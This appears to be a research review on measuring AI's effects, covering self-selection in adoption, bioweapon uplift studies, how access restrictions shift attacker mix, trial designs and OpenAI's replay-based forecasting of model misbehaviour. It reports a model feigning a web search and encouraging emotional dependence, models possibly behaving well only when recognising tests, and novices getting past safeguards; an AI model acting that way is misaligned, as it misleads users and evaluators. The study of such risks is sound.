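People who choose by gain need to know how well they would do alone. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2025), in *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, tested how much this knowledge matters. Participants estimated the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21, and the researchers randomly varied who had help from AI. Ability was the share of judgments a participant got right without help. Calibration was how closely the participant's confidence matched that share:

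> calibration = −|average confidence − accuracy|

A perfectly calibrated person scores zero. Someone who is right 70% of the time but 90% confident on average scores −20 percentage points.

People with lower ability gained more from AI. Among people of equal ability, those with better calibration gained more, so the largest gains went to people who had low ability and knew it. Caplin and colleagues estimate that AI would have reduced inequality in performance nearly twice as much if everyone had been perfectly calibrated.

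Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked for the same pattern among 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. Misreading an X-ray can harm a patient, but these were old cases and nobody acted on the readings. With AI, the radiologists' agreement with a panel of five experts rose from 90.1% to 90.6%. The gain was 0.69 points larger for radiologists one standard deviation less accurate than average, holding calibration constant, and 0.49 points larger for those one standard deviation better calibrated, holding accuracy constant.

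By these figures, a radiologist one standard deviation below average in accuracy and one above average in calibration would gain about 1.7 points, while a radiologist with the reverse profile would lose about 0.7. Both combinations are unusual, because accurate radiologists tended to be well calibrated too. The calibration result is also fragile, since it was no longer statistically significant when Martin used either of two other measures of how well confidence matched accuracy.

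In both experiments the researchers decided who had AI, so neither shows who would have chosen it. But both give a reason to doubt that the people who choose AI are the ones who would gain from it. In an invented example, two workers each get 70% of cases right alone, but one believes she gets 90% right and the other believes he gets 50% right. Both know that the AI is right 80% of the time. He adopts it, follows its answers and gains 10 points, while she declines and misses the same gain. If the AI were right only 60% of the time, and both knew it, she would still decline, but he would still adopt it and would lose 10 points. A trial that gave the tool only to people who judge their own accuracy correctly would miss this harm.

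Experience with AI does not necessarily correct such mistakes. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people overestimate how much time and effort AI saves on simple tasks. Using it on just two tasks made the error worse and led people to use AI more on later ones. The Danish workers, by contrast, raised their estimates of the time ChatGPT would save but did not adopt it, possibly because many faced employer restrictions or lacked training.

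People may also prefer a less effective form of AI for reasons other than error. In the bargaining experiment in *Choose Your Agent*, 44% of participants preferred an AI that suggested moves, and only 19% preferred one that bargained for them. Yet groups increased their total gains significantly only when they could let the AI bargain. Participants often changed or ignored the AI's suggested moves. Those who preferred suggestions may have misjudged which version worked better, or valued control more than the extra gains.

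### Patients who bring AI advice to a doctor

The Chinese hospital experiment is more relevant to safety because it studied real medical decisions after patients had chosen whether to use a chatbot. Chen and colleagues found that access to the chatbot raised the share of visits with a diagnostic test by 2.7 percentage points, from 23%. Among patients who used the chatbot because they had access, the estimated rise was 16 points. These changes were in line with the chatbot's advice, which attached warnings to about 70% of its general mentions of medication but recommended tests without reservation about 95% of the time.

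Prescriptions fell and tests rose mainly among patients whose doctors said they were open to patients' views. Neither changed much among patients of doctors who emphasised their own authority. Even when patients choose whether to use a tool, its effect can therefore depend on their doctors. An estimate from this hospital may not hold at one where doctors are less open to patients' views.

It is unclear whether the patients were safer. Those with access were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, but the result was only marginally significant, and they may have returned less often because they sought less care, not because they were healthier. They also said they were less likely to follow their doctor's advice, which would protect patients from unnecessary treatment but harm those who needed to be treated.

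### Potential and realised effects

*Who Uses AI (and How)?*, which the economist Alex Imas co-wrote, offers one way to reconcile the studies of assigned and voluntary use. It suggests that controlled studies measure AI's potential effect, because researchers choose a suitable task, make sure people use the tool and often train them, while field studies measure its actual effect, which also depends on people's own choices and the support they get. If so, novices with enough training and support should also make large gains in ordinary work, as they do in experiments.

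In a survey by the consulting firm BCG, 82% of employees whose leaders supported AI used it regularly, compared with 41% of those without such support. The support may not have caused the higher use, since firms where AI is more useful may also encourage it more.

As stated, though, the idea is hard to disprove. The review defines the "adoption margin" to include everything between having access to AI and benefiting from it, so almost any disappointing field result counts as a failure of adoption. The prediction about training is easier to test. Researchers could repeat the Kenyan experiment and teach some owners to judge which suggestions suit their business. If the weaker businesses still lost money after their owners were trained, poor support would be a less convincing explanation.

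Some controlled studies count against the idea that AI has the most potential to help novices. The review cites an internal Google evaluation in which more experienced developers benefited more. It also describes an experiment in which 52 developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with AI assistance. They were no faster on average than developers without it, and those who delegated most of the work scored below 40% on a later test. The radiologists gained only half a percentage point on average even though the researchers supplied the AI, so a failure to adopt the tool can't explain such small gains.

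The two kinds of study also often measure different outcomes. Assigned trials usually measure how well people work with AI, while Riedl and Bogert measured how well people later played without it. A tool could improve the first without improving the second, regardless of who used it. Riedl and Bogert add that experiments often reward performance directly. One writing experiment paid a bonus of up to $14 on top of a $10 fee, which may have made people try harder than they would at work.

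People who are free to choose can leave a tool alone when it would hurt them, but people in a trial of compulsory use can't. Voluntary use could therefore do better than compulsory use, though the word "potential" also suggests that it can't. The review describes a study of about 100,000 software engineers at 500 firms, where only about half had started using AI coding tools 18 months after their firm adopted them. Coding activity still rose by 8.5%, with no measurable decline in quality. The gains seemed slightly larger for senior engineers, though the difference could be due to chance. The study had no comparable group required to use the tools, so it can't show whether the engineers who held back were missing a benefit or avoiding a loss.

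## Dangerous users and the people who stand in for them in uplift studies

The engineers and business owners in those studies mostly bore the consequences of their own choices. People who use AI to attack others do not. The formula for the change in harm still applies, with the effect split into the change in an attacker's chance of success and the severity of a success:

> expected added harm = sum over groups of (people who would attempt harm × adoption rate × change in chance of success × severity)

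In an invented population, 1,000 unskilled people and 20 skilled ones would attempt an attack. Suppose for now that every success is equally severe.

| | Would-be attackers | Adoption rate | Rise in chance of success | Added successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled | 1,000 | 30% | 0.1 points | 0.3 |
| Skilled | 20 | 90% | 5 points | 0.9 |

Skilled people are 2% of the attackers and account for three-quarters of the added successes. Even a perfect study of novices alone would therefore measure only a quarter of the total. If a skilled attacker's success also did ten times as much damage, the study would cover only about 3% of the added damage. Part of the skilled group's larger share comes from its higher adoption. If everyone used the tool, the two groups would add one success each.

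AI can produce the rises in the table while helping novices and experts in the same proportion. If it multiplies everyone's chance of success by 1.5, an unskilled attacker goes from 0.2% to 0.3% and a skilled one from 10% to 15%.

The result depends on how many would-be attackers of each kind there are, which nobody knows. With 3,000 unskilled attackers instead of 1,000, the two groups would contribute equally. There are a few known cases of skilled attackers. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology, and a senior biodefence researcher probably sent the anthrax letters of 2001 in the United States. But we know of these people because they got far enough to be noticed, so their cases are little help in estimating how many unskilled people would try.

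The number of attempts may also change. If 500 more unskilled people tried only because they had the tool, each would add their whole 0.3% chance of success, not just the change in that chance. Together they would add an expected 1.5 successes, more than the 1.2 in the table.

### A trial with novices in a real laboratory

To estimate the change in the chance of success, researchers run uplift studies, experiments that measure how much AI access improves people's performance at a task, often a dangerous one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public uplift study conducted in a biology laboratory. Its 153 participants, recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates, and all had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques.

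For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. They had a stocked laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions. A randomly chosen half could use the internet but not AI. The other half could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

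Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.76). None of the individual tasks showed a significant difference. Growing human cells came closest, with 69% succeeding with AI and 55% without it. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.6. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task.

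The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a modest one. The team had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. It could not have detected a rise as small as the 0.1 percentage points in the invented example, since one extra success among 77 people raises the rate by 1.3 points.

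Hong and colleagues also found that participants' gains did not differ significantly by reasoning ability, biology experience or previous use of AI. But they could check this only for the cell-growing task, and everyone in the trial was a novice, so the result is not evidence about skilled people.

The same generation of models helped novices far more with on-screen tasks than with lab work, so good answers on a screen evidently did not lead to finished experiments. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave hard written and coding problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Participants were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it. With AI, they also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

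### What has changed in the models

The result may already be out of date if the novices failed because the models gave bad advice, but better models would not have helped them much if the problem was a lack of hands-on skill.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was often wrong, but that 2026 models were more accurate than those of mid-2025. In their illustration, an older model recommends the wrong materials and the wrong method, while a newer one gets both right. This is good evidence that incorrect advice has become less of an obstacle, but it doesn't show that the novices would have succeeded with correct advice.

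Inexperience may also be a weaker obstacle than many people assume. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that biosecurity professionals risk relying on it too much as a barrier. The trial gives their argument some support, because more than half of the participants without AI taught themselves to grow human cells, a skill that people usually learn from a mentor and that the researchers had expected to be hard.

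Developers have become more cautious. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that it was conservatively treating the model as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known biological or chemical weapons. This is a precaution rather than a measured effect, but it would be a mistake to use the 2025 trial as an estimate for such a model. Hong and colleagues themselves warn against treating their result as a worst case.

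### Skill, motive and persistence

Researchers can't recruit terrorists for an uplift study, so they have to assume which traits of real attackers matter and recruit people who have them. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for how AI developers should report tests of dangerous capabilities. It mainly covers benchmarks, but an appendix gives preliminary guidance on uplift studies, drawn from interviews with people who have run them.

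Participants recruited for convenience can lead a study to overestimate or underestimate uplift. An AI company's own staff may be better with technology than many attackers, and people with security clearances may know more about the subject. McCaslin and colleagues want researchers to report how they found participants, what they meant by "novice", and participants' age, education and experience.

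Uplift studies can match dangerous users' skill more easily than their motivation. The standard notes that threat models often involve highly motivated, persistent people, and suggests paying participants a fair hourly wage plus bonuses for reaching milestones. Hong and colleagues paid by the hour, with a bonus at the end. In Zhang and colleagues' study, most of the people who did the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no reward for performance. Without that reward, they had less temptation to cheat but also less reason to try hard.

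Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) also see a problem with bonuses, because money may attract people who approach the work differently. In their pilot, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein. None of the ten had worked in a biology lab. The researchers conclude that drawing a truly representative sample is "probably impossible".

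Their results also show how much persistence can matter. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished the task, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three, so a study that allowed only one attempt would have found a gap twice as large. But with groups this small, chance could explain all of these differences, and experts helped people who got stuck.

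Persistence can also make the effect larger. Suppose a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time without AI and 2% with it, and that attempts are independent. For someone who tries once, AI adds 1 percentage point. For someone who tries 20 times, it raises the chance of at least one success from 18% to 33%, a gain of 15 points. For someone who tries 200 times, the gain falls to about 12 points, because they would probably have succeeded without AI.

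Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the number of study participants given AI should be about one divided by the probability that the attacker would give up after a failure. If that probability is 1%, the study needs at least 100 people with AI. Such an attacker would make about 100 attempts on average before quitting, so the study would contain roughly as many attempts as one determined person would make. But 100 people who each try once don't learn from each other's mistakes, and an effect that appears in 1% of people would be absent from a group of 100 more than a third of the time.

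Real attackers have other advantages. Participants in the Boston trial had at most 156 hours in the laboratory and could not study the tasks at home or ask another person for help. Of those with AI, 40% never showed it a picture of their work, and someone with a year to spare could learn to use the models better. But the trial supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to find.

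### Evidence from trained biologists

The outcome in the invented example depends on the 20 skilled attackers, and the evidence about people like them comes mostly from written plans. For its April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs, but no background in weapons, to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used the new model made 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for the 10 people who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

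Whether that counts as uplift depends on the measure. The protocols had fewer fatal errors, but none was complete, so nobody succeeded if the measure is a working protocol. The comparison between models is also rough. Users of Claude Opus 4.5, an even older model, averaged 5.6 errors, but they had four days for the task and the others had three.

Experts who tested Mythos Preview disagreed about which users it helps most. The system card calls the model a force-multiplier of existing capabilities, but several experts thought it helped most where the user knew least. One of them warned that people may fail to notice its mistakes outside their own field.

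Tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 suggest that AI can make up for missing specialist knowledge, but that the user's skill still matters. In one exercise that Anthropic reports, teams used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the teams with a plant disease specialist from those with a general microbiologist, though all the biologists had PhDs. In the wider testing, people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward.

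A little evidence comes from real use. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which Anthropic found scientists using Claude for biology research that raised concerns about weapons. These cases confirm that some worrying users are skilled, but they don't give an adoption rate, and a company may notice scientists more easily because their questions are more technical.

### Whether AI widens the pool

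Defenders of novice studies can reply that such studies answer the narrower question of whether AI increases the number of people capable of causing great harm. In a post published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, a researcher on the Boston trial writes that the trial directly addressed only one threat, a novice who uses AI to do laboratory work they otherwise could not. He thinks studies of expert teams are also essential but much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is difficult to define when the research is new.

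The narrower question matters because there are so many more novices. Suppose a later model raised 5% of the 300 unskilled adopters to the level of a skilled attacker with AI, who succeeds 15% of the time. Those 15 people would add about 2.2 successes, nearly twice the total in the original example. Zhang and colleagues conclude from their results on a screen that the number of people with access to enough rare knowledge to attempt misuse is already growing.

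In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 successful forecasters and specialists in biosecurity and virology what the Boston trial would find and what it would mean. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would finish without AI and 27% with it. After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

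They then imagined a repeat of the trial in which 5% of novices finished without AI and 25% with it. Their median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If the increase came entirely from a fivefold rise in the risk from novices, novices would have accounted for roughly a third of the original risk. The novices' implied share is probably smaller, because a model that helped them this much would presumably also help skilled people. These estimates are opinions, but they suggest that the forecasters see novices as a substantial part of the risk, though not all of it.

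### How restrictions change the mix

Developers can influence adoption by refusing some requests or checking who is asking. In the invented example, suppose a restriction cuts adoption from 30% to 10% among unskilled attackers, but only from 90% to 80% among skilled ones, who are more determined. The number of attackers using the tool falls by almost two-thirds, from 318 to 116, but added successes fall by only a quarter, from 1.2 to 0.9. A company that measured the restriction's benefit by the number of people turned away would greatly overstate it.

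The assumption that restrictions mainly deter casual users is plausible but largely untested. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting the information they needed despite the models' safeguards, which suggests that refusals in mid-2025 did little to stop even novices. But some of the participants had experience in testing models, their tasks were legitimate, and the study did not compare casual users with determined ones. Developers have also changed their safeguards since then.

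Identity checks also change the mix of users. According to R&D World, Claude Fable 5.1, the version of Anthropic's model for general users, passes flagged biology research questions to a less capable model. Selected American organisations can get fuller access through an invitation-only programme. This keeps the most capable help away from most unskilled attackers. But checking credentials selects for skill, so it protects the public only if it also screens for intent or if the fear of being identified deters people. The sender of the anthrax letters had excellent credentials, if the usual account is right. There is no public evidence yet on how the programme has changed who uses the model.

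Openly released models limit what any one company's restrictions can achieve, because a developer cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. If the 202 attackers whom the restriction turned away all switched to an open model that gave them half as much help, the restriction would prevent 0.15 successes instead of 0.3. If the open model were just as good, the restriction would prevent none. Any estimate of how many would-be attackers would switch, and how much an open model would help them, is still a guess.

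ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis which argues that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly cannot stop a state programme, which other countries have to deter instead. This is an argument about incentives, not an empirical finding. If it is right, the benefit of restricting a model depends heavily on how much of the risk comes from individuals, which studies of novices cannot measure.

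## Ways to measure the effect on the people who will use the tool

Researchers can't recruit terrorists for a study, but they can easily find future users of a chatbot or a coding assistant. They can offer these people the tool, require them to use it, let them choose, or study what existing users do with it, and each design estimates a different quantity.

| Design | What it estimates | What it misses |
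|---|---|---|
| One group must use the tool and the other must not | Average effect among participants | Who would have chosen the tool |
| A random half get an offer of the tool | Effect of the offer, and effect of use on compliers | People who would use it anyway, and people who refuse it |
| Some people are assigned and others choose | Separate effects on choosers and refusers | Any difference between choosing a tool and having to use it |
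| A new model answers real users' past messages | How often the model misbehaves in existing users' conversations | Non-users, and what happens to users afterwards |
| A platform's users are compared with the population | Which groups the platform over- or underrepresents | The tool's effect on anyone |

### Offering the tool at random

In an encouragement experiment, researchers randomise access and leave use to the participants. The hospital chatbot trial in China had this design. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial at the online retailer Alibaba, where 2,895 customer service staff had an AI assistant for four weeks in early 2024 and 3,045 others worked without it. The assistant suggested a diagnosis of each customer's problem and a solution. Staff could send a suggestion unchanged, edit it or ignore it. Those with access used the assistant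 in about 29% of their chats on an average day, but 18% never used it.

Access cut the time needed to identify a customer's problem by 7.9% and raised customers' ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. Dividing these effects by the rise in use, as in the formula for compliers, gives effects of use about four times as large, at 27.6% and 0.184 points. Neither access nor use detectably changed how often customers came back with the same problem within three days, so there is no sign that more problems were solved.

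The effect of access describes what happened when Alibaba switched the assistant on. The effect of use is partly an extrapolation, because it compares using AI in every chat with using it in none, and only 6% of the staff used it in every chat. The estimate is also valid only if access affects outcomes solely through use. In support of this, Ni and colleagues found no significant change among staff who had the assistant but never used it.

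Unlike most AI studies, the trial by Ni and colleagues measured adoption and effect in the same groups. They sorted staff into fifths by their customer ratings before the trial. The lowest-rated fifth used the assistant in 39.3% of chats, and access to it raised their ratings by 0.81 points. The highest-rated fifth used it in 18.3% of chats, and access lowered their ratings by 0.28 points. Their customers also came back slightly more often. The effect of using the assistant, rather than just having access to it, was +2.14 points for the lowest-rated fifth and −1.51 for the highest-rated. The average effect of use across these two groups would have been +0.32 points if they had used the assistant equally, but it was +0.98 when weighted by their actual use. The group that benefited used the assistant more, as Roy's model would predict, and this raised the average effect.

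The difference between the groups is suspiciously large, though. Some of the lowest-rated staff had probably just had a few unlucky weeks, and their ratings should have recovered with or without AI. The average rating of the lowest-rated staff with the assistant rose by 0.80 points during the trial, so an estimated effect of 0.81 implies that similar staff without it did not improve at all. Ni and colleagues say they compared staff within the same fifth, which should remove the effect of luck, but these figures would also fit a comparison with staff at every level. In that case, luck evening out would produce apparent gains at the bottom and losses at the top. The finding that weaker staff used the assistant more does not depend on which comparison was made.

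Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, studied 211 students at an American college. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Some were allowed to use AI and the rest were not. Everyone then took a test without help. Permission raised recorded use of the study's ChatGPT accounts by 65.9 percentage points. It raised test scores by 7.2 points, from 56.3%, and the estimated effect of actually using AI was 10.4 points. A week later, students who had been allowed to use AI still scored 3.9 points higher, but the evidence for this gain is weaker (p = 0.07).

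The first result overstates learning because students with access to AI also broke the rules more often during the test itself, which random assignment could not prevent. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this rule-breaking accounts for 17% to 22% of the gain. It also inflates the estimated effect of use. Nobody broke the rules in the test a week later.

The experiment also randomised only access to the chatbot, so it provides much weaker evidence about different ways of using AI. Students who had the chatbot explain things kept their gains, while those who had it write for them did not. But students chose how to use it, and only 9% of users, about seven people, relied on it purely to do the work.

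More than 80% of students at the college already used AI, so the experiment in effect took it away from half of its participants. Those participants probably accepted this because the session lasted only an hour. The recruitment material also described "a study on learning" without mentioning AI, so nobody could decline to sign up to avoid losing it.

### When people refuse to go without

METR (2026) had no such protection in its experiment on software developers. In early 2025 it had found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). In August 2025 it began a second study, which collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

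By February 2026, METR considered the results unreliable. More developers were declining to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among participants, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Some participants left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and one finished none of the tasks they had to do without it.

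In the raw data, returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the selection probably makes AI look less helpful than it is, and that AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. But it calls the data only very weak evidence for the size of that increase.

To see how this bias works, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would all take equally long without AI, and AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 50% on the other four. The average saving is 26%. If she submits all six tasks with the smaller saving but only two of the four with the larger one, the trial will measure 20%.

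METR's view of the bias depends on developers being able to tell, at least roughly, which tasks AI will speed up. This is plausible when the difference is between two hours and 20 hours. It is less certain for smaller differences, since METR found in an earlier study that developers' estimates of their speed-up can be quite unreliable. Contractor and Reyes found that students who had worked without AI overestimated how much it would have raised their scores. If developers hold back tasks on which they *wrongly* expect a large gain, the bias shrinks or could even reverse. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made the time spent on each task hard to record.

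An experiment on companion chatbots could understate their harm if the people they harmed most were also the least willing to enrol and risk being assigned to a month without them.

METR is considering several other designs. Shorter, better-paid experiments should lose fewer participants, but they can't measure effects that build up slowly. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from holding tasks back, but would reveal less about the work they choose to do. Assigning each developer to use AI on all tasks or none would also reduce selection between tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part.

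### Letting some participants choose

Another approach is to include people's preferences in the experiment by letting some participants choose their treatment and assigning others at random. *A LATE-Targeting Experimental Design for Multi-Arm RCTs* (2026) cites a 1989 proposal by Rücker for such a trial. *Persuading the Enemy* (2019) uses a design of this kind to study whether partisan news polarises its audience or merely attracts people who are already polarised. The design lets the researchers estimate how the same programme affects people with different tastes.

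DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing*, set out a simple version with three randomly assigned groups. One group must go without the treatment, one must have it, and one may choose. Because assignment is random, each group contains about the same share of people who would choose the treatment. With harm as the outcome, their formulas become:

> effect on choosers = (harm with free choice − harm with no tool) / share who choose the tool
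>
> effect on refusers = (harm when everyone has the tool − harm with free choice) / share who refuse it

The first formula works because refusers go without the tool in both groups it compares, so any difference must come from the choosers. In the second, choosers have the tool in both groups, so the difference comes from the refusers.

The original invented population, in which 24% of people adopt the tool, would produce these results:

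| Group | Harms per 1,000 people |
|---|---|
| Nobody has the tool | 3.80 |
| Everyone has the tool | 3.50 |
| People choose | 3.98 |

The effect on choosers is (3.98 − 3.80) / 0.24, or +0.75 per 1,000. The effect on refusers is (3.50 − 3.98) / 0.76, or −0.63 per 1,000. The tool therefore harms choosers, although it would protect refusers if they used it. The analyst can learn this without knowing who is vulnerable, or even that vulnerability changes the tool's effect.

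A three-group trial also works where reweighting failed. When isolated people were both the most likely to adopt the tool and the most harmed by it, and nobody had recorded isolation, the true effect on adopters was +1.5 but reweighting gave +0.75. In a three-group trial, harm in the free-choice group would rise to 4.16, and the formula would give (4.16 − 3.80) / 0.24 = +1.5.

The same data show whether people who choose the tool differ in risk from those who refuse it. In the original example, refusers in the free-choice group suffer 2.95 harms per 1,000 without the tool, while the whole population would suffer 3.80. The choosers' rate without the tool must therefore be higher, and it works out to 6.5.

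DiTraglia and colleagues ran their trial with about 4,500 customers of a Mexico City pawnshop lender. Borrowers leave gold as security and lose it if they don't repay. The usual contract had no payment schedule, and 44% of loans ended in default. A contract with monthly payments and a small late fee cut the average borrower's costs by 183 pesos, or 19%, and reduced defaults by 7.7 percentage points. But only 11% of borrowers chose the new contract when they were given the choice.

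The contract would have saved the 89% who refused it an average of 192 pesos, slightly more than the average for all borrowers. DiTraglia and colleagues found no evidence that those who chose the contract saved more than those who refused it, which is what an economist would expect if people chose by how much they stood to gain. Their preferred explanation, which they say they can't prove, is overconfidence. Borrowers put their chance of recovering their gold at 92% on average, but only 54% of those with the usual contract recovered it. People who think they are safe see no reason to accept protection, so if users of AI make the same mistake, a safety feature that they must switch on themselves could miss many of the people it would help.

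The design works only if a tool affects a person the same way whether they choose it or are required to use it. DiTraglia and colleagues point out that this could fail for drug rehabilitation, where someone who would have gone willingly may respond differently if ordered to go. A companion chatbot could have the same problem, since someone required to talk to it every day may come to resent it. Researchers must also fully control who has the treatment. The pawnshop's computer system allowed only the assigned contract, but nobody can keep a control group away from every chatbot for months, and it would be unethical to make vulnerable people use one that might harm them.

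Rare harms also require very large trials. A trial would need almost 1.9 million people in each of those two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 3.80 and 3.98 harms per 1,000. The design is therefore more practical for common outcomes, such as poor sleep or a missed medical appointment.

### The case for measuring deployment directly

Experiments on people are slow, so the model tested in a year-long trial may be obsolete by the time it ends, and the participants may be unlike the eventual users. A company with hundreds of millions of users already has records of what they ask and what the model replies. Heavy users make up a larger share of these records, even if nobody knows who they are, and researchers can study the records without asking anyone to go without AI. The records include far more conversations than any trial could, so they can reveal behaviour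 that occurs once in tens of thousands of replies.

These records describe a model already in use, but a developer wants to know about the next one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's solution. The team takes a random sample of messages that users sent to the previous model and removes identifying details. The candidate model then writes a new reply to each message, given only the conversation up to that point. Another model checks each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as encouraging self-harm or inventing facts. The share of replies with each problem is the forecast for the new model. After release, the team runs the same check on real conversations to test the forecast.

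Among types of prohibited content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had previously caused failures, was right in only seven. When Williams and colleagues asked a model whether a conversation was a test, it classed 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional tests. This makes it less likely that a model will behave well only because it recognises a test.

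But for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, the replay method's forecasts were no better on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would stay the same, though they were better in 11 of 20 categories. They beat the forecasts based on difficult prompts (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues do not treat this result as confirmatory because they had corrected errors in the data after seeing the outcomes. The replay method is most useful, and a warning matters most, when a new model behaves very differently from the old one.

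Some errors were large, including one in a category that matters for vulnerable users. Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would encourage emotional dependence in 10.6 of every 100,000 replies, down from 12.6 for the previous model, but the rate rose to 32.1. The biggest error was for a minor fault, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. This was 21 times as common as forecast.

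Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the replay system and the real product. With a perfect replay system, changes in users' conversations would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5. This result suggests the mix of conversations changes only modestly from one version of ChatGPT to the next, but it is weaker evidence about a new product or a new feature that attracts different people. Misbehaviour rates often varied more over time under the same model than they changed when a new model replaced it, although OpenAI was also adjusting the models' instructions during those periods.

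Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's records, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users agreed to the release of their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of about 2.4 on average, compared with about 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found much larger errors for faults involving tools and longer tasks. About two-thirds of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages, so the sample was of little use for testing a model's behaviour on a long task or in a long emotional exchange.

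### From a reply to a person

The replay method partly solves the problem of unrepresentative test questions, but its sample comes from people who used the previous model. It misses people who avoided that model but would try the new one, and people who will never use either. It also misses some current users, because Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Someone with an embarrassing or frightening problem may be especially likely to use a temporary chat.

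A rate per reply also doesn't show how much each person is exposed. If 32.1 in every 100,000 replies encourage dependence, and these replies are spread evenly, someone who sends ten messages a week will see one about every six years, while someone who sends 1,000 a week will see about 17 a year. In practice, the replies are probably concentrated among people who talk to the chatbot about their feelings, so the difference may be even larger.

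Most importantly, rating replies doesn't measure what happens in users' lives. One user may ignore a message that encourages dependence, while another stops calling a friend. Logs also don't record what would have happened without the chatbot. A model could give more bad replies than its predecessor and still do less harm if its good replies helped more people. A conversation with no prohibited content could still replace one with a doctor. The replay method also rates only the next reply, so it can't measure how a user changes over several months. It is a good way to compare how two models behave with the same users, but it doesn't estimate the tool's effect on those users.

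Very rare failures are hard to detect even with this much data. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

### How the choice of platform changes the answer

Results from one company's users may not hold for another's, as Yin and Ogut (2026) show in *Who Uses AI?* with research on employment. Economists use chat records to estimate how exposed each occupation is to AI, then test whether employment has fallen in the more exposed ones. Yin and Ogut kept the statistical method fixed and changed only the chat records used to calculate exposure.

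An increase of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points with the earliest records from the consumer version of Claude, and 0.22 points with the latest. With records from Claude's business customers, the estimates were positive but not statistically significant, so this reversal is weak evidence. In a separate analysis of official job forecasts, the same increase in exposure was associated with ten-year employment growth that was 1.50 points lower with records from Microsoft's Copilot and 1.74 points higher with records from ChatGPT.

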